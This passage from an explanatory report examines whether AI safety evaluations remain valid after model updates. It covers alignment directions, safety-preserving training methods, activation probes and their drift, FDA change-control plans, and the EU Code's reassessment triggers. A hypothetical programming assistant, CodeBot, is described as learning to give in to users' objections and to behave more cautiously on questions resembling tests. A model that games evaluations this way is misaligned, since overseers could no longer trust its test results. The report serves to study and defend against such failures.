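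They subtracted each model's weights before alignment (the training that makes it helpful and safe) from its weights afterwards, and found the patterns that accounted for most of the difference. They then trained the aligned model further and kept only the part of the new update that followed those patterns. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns. In one experiment, four fifths of the new data were mathematics problems and one fifth were harmful answers. These are the results for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, with harmfulness rated from 1 to 5 by another language model:

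| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Random half of the directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| All of it | 60% | 2.16 |

The alignment directions accounted for more of both the useful learning and the harm than random directions did. Removing them from an update reduced both, so a developer could not filter out the harm and keep the mathematical learning. The researchers repeated the tests with directions taken from training on safe answers alone and reached the same conclusion.

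They also measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap, and found that harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. If safety had its own directions, harmful training should have overlapped most with alignment training, because the two push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

This result and the finding that 3% of the weights matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks can both be true. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest changes that alignment makes, while Wei and colleagues first discarded whatever ordinary tasks needed and examined what was left. A small safety-specific remainder can exist even if the largest changes serve many purposes. The study of directions is also compatible with the layer results, because it tested filtering an update, not freezing layers. However, it weakens the case that a developer can protect safety by blocking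 a few directions without impairing learning.

### Steering safety training away from other abilities

Some methods published in 2026 try to limit interference without isolating anything. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, address the damage that safety training does to general ability. Their method, OGPSA, works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of reference examples for each ability to be protected, such as truthfulness.
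2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set. Together these gradients span the directions in which a small step would change the reference losses.
3. Before each step of safety training, subtract from the safety gradient any part that lies in those directions.
4. Recompute the reference gradients every few steps, because they change as the weights move.

If $g$ is the safety gradient and $u_1, \dots, u_M$ are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the step follows

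$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{j=1}^{M}(g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

In the two-weight model from the first section, the earlier output is $w_1+w_2$, so it changes fastest in the direction $(1, 1)$. Training on the new input pushes the weights in the direction $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the part that lies along $(1, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, so training raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. The weights move from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$, the weights that solve both tasks.

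The result is perfect there because the model is linear. For large models, Sun and colleagues describe the protection as local and approximate. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on model answers and then on preferences between answers. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
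| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

OGPSA preserved most of what ordinary safety training lost on two of the general tests, but general knowledge fell further than without it, probably because the method protects very little. In the preference-training experiments, it used only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, in a model with seven billion weights. Each direction comes from an average over at most a few hundred examples, so individual answers can change even when the average loss doesn't.

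The directions also go out of date quickly. In a run with preference training alone, the factual score was 3.4 when the program recomputed them every five steps and 1.5 when it never did, which is about the same as with no protection. And if the model already answers the reference examples perfectly, the gradient of their loss is zero, so the method has nothing to subtract until some damage has occurred. For these reasons OGPSA can't certify that earlier capabilities are unchanged, although it is faster than mixing in general data. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in, and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither.

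A developer updating a model that is already safe has the opposite problem and could try using refusals as the reference examples, but the same limits would apply. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found also suggests that subtracting the refusal directions would remove some of the useful learning.

### Choosing which examples to train on

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to protect safeguards during later training. They found that harmless examples with large gradients, which cause the largest weight changes, weaken refusals most. These tend to be tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the expected reply differs greatly from the longer one the model would give. The researchers believe that such examples return the model towards its behaviour before safety training.

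Their program drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch of training data. It calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example, then trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The researchers trained three models this way, each on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

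| Model | All examples | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

For Llama, random selection achieved almost half of the improvement, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. Llama's standard deviation was 17 points, nearly as large as the average, partly because safety changed from one stage to the next. Before this training, the compliance rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama, so even the best method left both models about five times as likely to comply as before.

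Limiting the size of every gradient hardly helped, with a rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples matters as well as the size of each step. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with a rate of 8.4%, but reduced accuracy on the new tasks by about a point. Computing the extra gradients increased the computation needed for training by 51%.

Selecting examples doesn't limit where the weights end up, because many moderate steps can add up to a large change. Bach and colleagues also estimate how far the weights can move before refusals collapse, by trying 100 random directions. This estimate is a useful warning sign, but it can't certify a region as safe, because a certificate has to cover every direction and training doesn't move the weights in a random one. Under Chen and colleagues' classification of continual learning methods, selection and projection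 would both count as ways of reducing collisions between old and new learning, not as isolation.

### Filters that read text and probes that read activations

A developer can avoid the problem of shared weights by putting a safeguard outside the model. For example, a text filter is a separate classifier that blocks any prompt or reply it labels harmful. If the filter's weights and software stay fixed, it labels the same text the same way however much the main model changes.

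That isolates the filter's verdicts, but an update can still change what the filter has to judge. The Welsh adapter described earlier would bring in Welsh prompts, and a filter that nobody tested in Welsh might miss the harmful ones.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of its text. It multiplies the activations at one layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Probes need little compute and can use information that isn't obvious from the text alone. But updating the main model changes the probe's input, just as retraining an embedding model changes the input to a certified linear layer.

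Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, and a harmful prompt produces $(2, 0)$, giving a score of 2. If an update rotates the activations by 30 degrees, they become about $(1.73, 1)$ and the score falls to 1.73. If it rotates them by 90 degrees, the score falls to zero. In both cases, the model still holds the same information and the probe's weights haven't changed.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was a chat model and the other a reasoning model made by distillation, which means training on answers written by a stronger model. Each value in the table is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher probe score than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

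| Base model | Probe on the base model | On the distilled model | On the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

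These results can be consistent with another finding by Ponkshe and colleagues, that harmful and useful prompts produce activations in overlapping directions. They compared the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations for both kinds of prompt range from −10 to 10 in one direction, but in another direction they are always 0 for useful prompts and 1 for harmful ones. Both kinds then share the same main direction, but a probe can still separate them perfectly using the other one.

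A working alarm needs the right threshold as well as a good ranking. If two safe prompts score −2 and −1 and two unsafe ones score 1 and 2, a threshold of zero separates them. If an update then adds 1.5 to every score, the ranking is still perfect, but one safe prompt now scores 0.5 and sets off the alarm. Tsatsos found signs of this problem on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At the original threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

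How well a probe works also depends on where in the text it reads the model's activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models still worked after those models were trained further, when the probes read activations at the words of a passage. They worked less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer, and barely worked there for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text.

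Text filters can misclassify safe requests that contain alarming words. Tsatsos compared the base-model probes with a simple classifier that counts short runs of characters. On prompts designed so that safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, the classifier scored 0.728 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931. On the separate set, it scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the advantage almost disappeared. A modern filter, itself a language model, might do much better than this classifier.

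A developer who keeps a probe through an update therefore has to test it on labelled prompts with the new model and set its threshold again. Alternatively, the developer can keep a frozen copy of the old model only to process each prompt and supply the probe with activations. The probe's classifications would then be as well isolated as a text filter's, but this requires running a second large model for every request.

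## When regulators and developers let an old evaluation stand

How much a developer retests after an update depends partly on rules. Under US guidance on medical devices, the regulator can approve planned changes in advance. A European code for the most capable general-purpose models instead leaves the developer to judge, for each change, whether the earlier assessment still applies.

### Medical devices

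A manufacturer normally needs a separate authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting certain changes approved along with the device itself, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends that a plan contain:

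1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and installing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make any change that the plan describes without applying again. FDA guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a decision flowchart (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

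Suppose a program detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two types of scanner, with a sensitivity of 90%. The plan allows retraining on images from more hospitals with the same scanners. The manufacturer must test each new version on 2,000 fresh images from patients with pneumonia, and must be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 88%. (A real plan would also set a limit for specificity.)

| Proposed update | Measured sensitivity | Lower 95% limit | Consequence |
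|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with ten new hospitals | 90.5% | 89.4% | The manufacturer may install it |
| Retrained with ten more | 88.5% | 87.3% | It fails the plan's test |
| Retrained for a third type of scanner | 91.0% | 89.9% | The plan doesn't cover it |
| Extended to detect tuberculosis | 90.5% | 89.4% | The plan doesn't cover it |

The last two updates pass the pneumonia test, but the manufacturer can't install them under this plan and may need a new submission. A plan therefore helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw.

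In this example the device's authorisation carries over to the new version, but the manufacturer tests every version again instead of relying on old test results. The FDA settles in advance which evidence will count. Four updates a year would require 8,000 fresh images of confirmed pneumonia, which may be more than a small manufacturer can collect.

The test measures only average performance, so a careful manufacturer could add a limit on negative flips. The fixed floor of 88% does prevent the accumulated loss that Feng and colleagues found when they compared each version only with the previous one.

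The manufacturer might reduce the amount of testing by freezing the old network, adding a module for the third scanner and selecting between them using the scanner type recorded in each file. The plan sets out how to validate each change, so the manufacturer could propose checking that outputs for the two old scanners are unchanged. This check requires no confirmed diagnoses, but the FDA would have to agree that it was enough.

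### One model in law, many versions to assess

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for these providers to meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories, so the Code's triggers for renewed testing apply to them in addition to any in their own policies.

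The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. This duty covers each update, so old evaluations don't necessarily remain valid.

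### What triggers a new assessment

Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and record the results in a report for the EU's AI Office. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must repeat the assessment. The Code gives these examples:

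| Ground for a new assessment | Why the old results may no longer be enough |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the report has occurred | The developer had already said that the justification would then fail |
| Further training, new tools or more computing time per answer | The model may be able to do more, or behave differently |
| A material change in how people use the model | The old tests may cover the wrong inputs |
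| A serious incident or near miss, even with a similar model | The old assessment may have missed a danger |
| Better evaluation methods, or doubts about the old ones | The old results may have been wrong from the start |

Of these grounds, only further training requires a change to the weights. The last can apply even if the model, its software and its users stay the same. Proving that an update changed nothing would show that the old result still describes the model, but not that the old test was good enough.

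A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a new assessment must finish the assessment before releasing the change. This could be difficult for a company that updates its model every week. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so three more updates could be ready before the evaluators finish evaluating the first.

Two provisions reduce the work. Developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and isolation could help by showing which old results still hold. Developers also choose trigger points for lighter tests, such as a certain amount of further training or elapsed time, and do more if these tests reveal a problem.

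Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (such as its access to tools) have not changed. Good evidence that a model is unchanged would therefore help a developer justify skipping the update.

The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The rules will usually not cover small firms that adapt a model every week, for which the cost of retesting matters most.

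### Relying on the assessment of another model

Under the Code, a developer can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a given risk, and then doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. If the comparison holds for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of three models that a company trains and releases together, where the developer demonstrates the safety of one and applies similar safeguards to another. According to the Code's glossary, such comparisons are between single versions, which suggests that an earlier version of the same model can also serve as the reference.

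The reference model must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for older models is a weakness because they can qualify without ever having gone through the assessment.

The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

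1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference.
3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other reasonable ground to expect one.

The second condition sets a maximum score, and a model that had lost half its knowledge of chemistry would easily stay within it. A certificate that the model has kept all its earlier capabilities therefore doesn't help to meet this condition.

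Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on accounting documents, and its score on 1,000 questions about dangerous chemistry rises from 62.0% to 62.5%. If one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the margin for chance is about 1.6 points at one-sided 95% confidence, so the true rise could be as much as 2.1 points. The Code gives no figure for a negligible margin, but it requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error. The developer could use a non-inferiority test in reverse, setting the largest acceptable rise in advance and checking that 2.1 points is below it.

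The third condition is harder for this model to meet. Li, Yao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. A chemistry benchmark may not reveal such a change, because it measures chemistry knowledge, which may not have increased. The published evidence gives a developer reasonable grounds to expect a difference, even if it never retested refusals and so knows of none. The accounting model can therefore qualify only after new tests of its safeguards.

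Adding a module to a frozen model raises a different problem. Suppose the developer adds the Welsh adapter described earlier, and the software turns it on only for Welsh text. The English benchmark scores don't change, so the model meets the second condition on those tests. But Welsh speakers may now be able to get information about dangerous chemistry from the frozen weights. This is arguably a new way for the risk to arise, and the adapter is a known difference that could increase it. The developer has to test the assembled system in Welsh, even though the old weights are unchanged.

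Published copies of the Code differ on the third condition. One lists architectural details and affordances among the differences to consider, but the Future of Life Institute's copy does not. Without further testing, the Welsh adapter should fail this condition under either wording, because both include the general clause about other reasonable grounds.

Small gains in capability could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, but ten in a row might. It doesn't specify whether a model that relied on this exemption can become the reference for the next one, though the requirement that a reference complete the full assessment suggests it can't. Comparing every version with the last fully assessed one avoids the problem.

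### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else built. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

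The threshold keeps small companies from taking on duties meant for large ones, but it is a poor indicator of whether behaviour has changed. When all the weights are trained, the computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so for a model pre-trained on two trillion tokens, the one-third threshold corresponds to about 670 billion tokens. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, 100 harmless examples undid most of a model's refusals. At 500 tokens each, those examples would total 50,000 tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

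The original developer still has some responsibility, because signatories must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. But these rules usually don't require the company that fine-tuned the model to repeat the original safety tests.

### Models that learn while people use them

All these rules are easiest to apply when a model has distinct versions. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published in January 2026, considers what happens when a deployed model's weights keep changing in response to its users. Its example is a programming assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from the suggestions that users accept, reject or correct. After six months, the old results could be wrong in three ways:

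- CodeBot has learned more about attacking software from security researchers who discussed it for legitimate reasons.
- It refuses less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason and are happier when it gives in.
- It has learned to recognise questions that resemble a test, and is more cautious with them than with ordinary requests.

None of these requires an attack. The second is particularly plausible because training on harmless data easily weakens refusals. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot gives in, the other five are satisfied too, so the feedback contains no sign that anything went wrong. The third is more speculative, and the essay presents it only as a possibility.

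A model that is tested continuously might learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The Code already partly addresses this by barring signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of external evaluators' test runs without permission. A company whose model learned from all its traffic would have to identify those runs and exclude them.

The essay distinguishes this kind of learning from memory features that store notes or retrieve documents, since a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Being able to delete a document helps when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't keep old test results valid, because a model with frozen weights can still answer differently once its stored notes change.

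According to the essay, continual learning at this scale had not reached the leading models by January 2026 and was probably still a long way off. A weaker version of the problem already exists wherever developers release ordinary updates faster than they can evaluate them.

The essay also claims that current regulation assumes a clear line between development and deployment. This is only partly true of the European Code, which requires assessment throughout a model's life. But the Code doesn't specify when thousands of tiny changes add up to a material one.

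### Four proposals and their technical counterparts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses but acknowledges that none is fully developed. Some already have working equivalents, at least on a small scale.

| Proposal | Closest working method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drift bounds, with a new evaluation if the model moves too far | Certified regions, or gates that measure changes in outputs | Certified regions have worked only for small networks or final layers, and gates check only stored inputs |
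| Logs of what the model learned | Saved versions and records of training data | Logs help explain a change afterwards but don't prevent it |
| Separation of stable and changing parts | Frozen models with adapters or added modules | Nobody has fully isolated a language model's safety training this way |
| Continuous certification | Repeated statistical tests | They need a steady supply of fresh, labelled cases |

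A drift bound needs a suitable measure of distance. In the two-weight model from the first section, moving the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$, a distance of 2.83, leaves the earlier output at 2. Moving them to $(1.5, 1.5)$, a distance of only 0.71, raises that output to 3. A distance limit of 1 would forbid the harmless change and allow the harmful one, so a useful bound has to measure behaviour or define a region in which the behaviour is proven to stay the same. Under the European Code, a developer could already adopt such a bound as a trigger point for further tests.

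Keeping logs is the easiest proposal to put into practice. If a developer saves the weights every day along with the data that changed them, it can find the day refusals began to fall and restore the previous day's version. Working out which of that day's conversations caused the fall is harder.

Continuous certification requires a large test set if the developer keeps reusing the same questions. Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing a model that changes daily for a year, with a pass or fail result each time, an allowance of one percentage point and 95% confidence overall, would take about 1.28 million independent cases. Testing less often reduces that number but leaves longer periods in which nobody knows whether the last result still holds.

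The essay also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals. Checking 50 known features after every batch of updates would be much faster than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But an intact mechanism doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, training on harmless data removed most refusals even though the weights behind them were frozen, so a monitor that checked only those weights would have detected no change.
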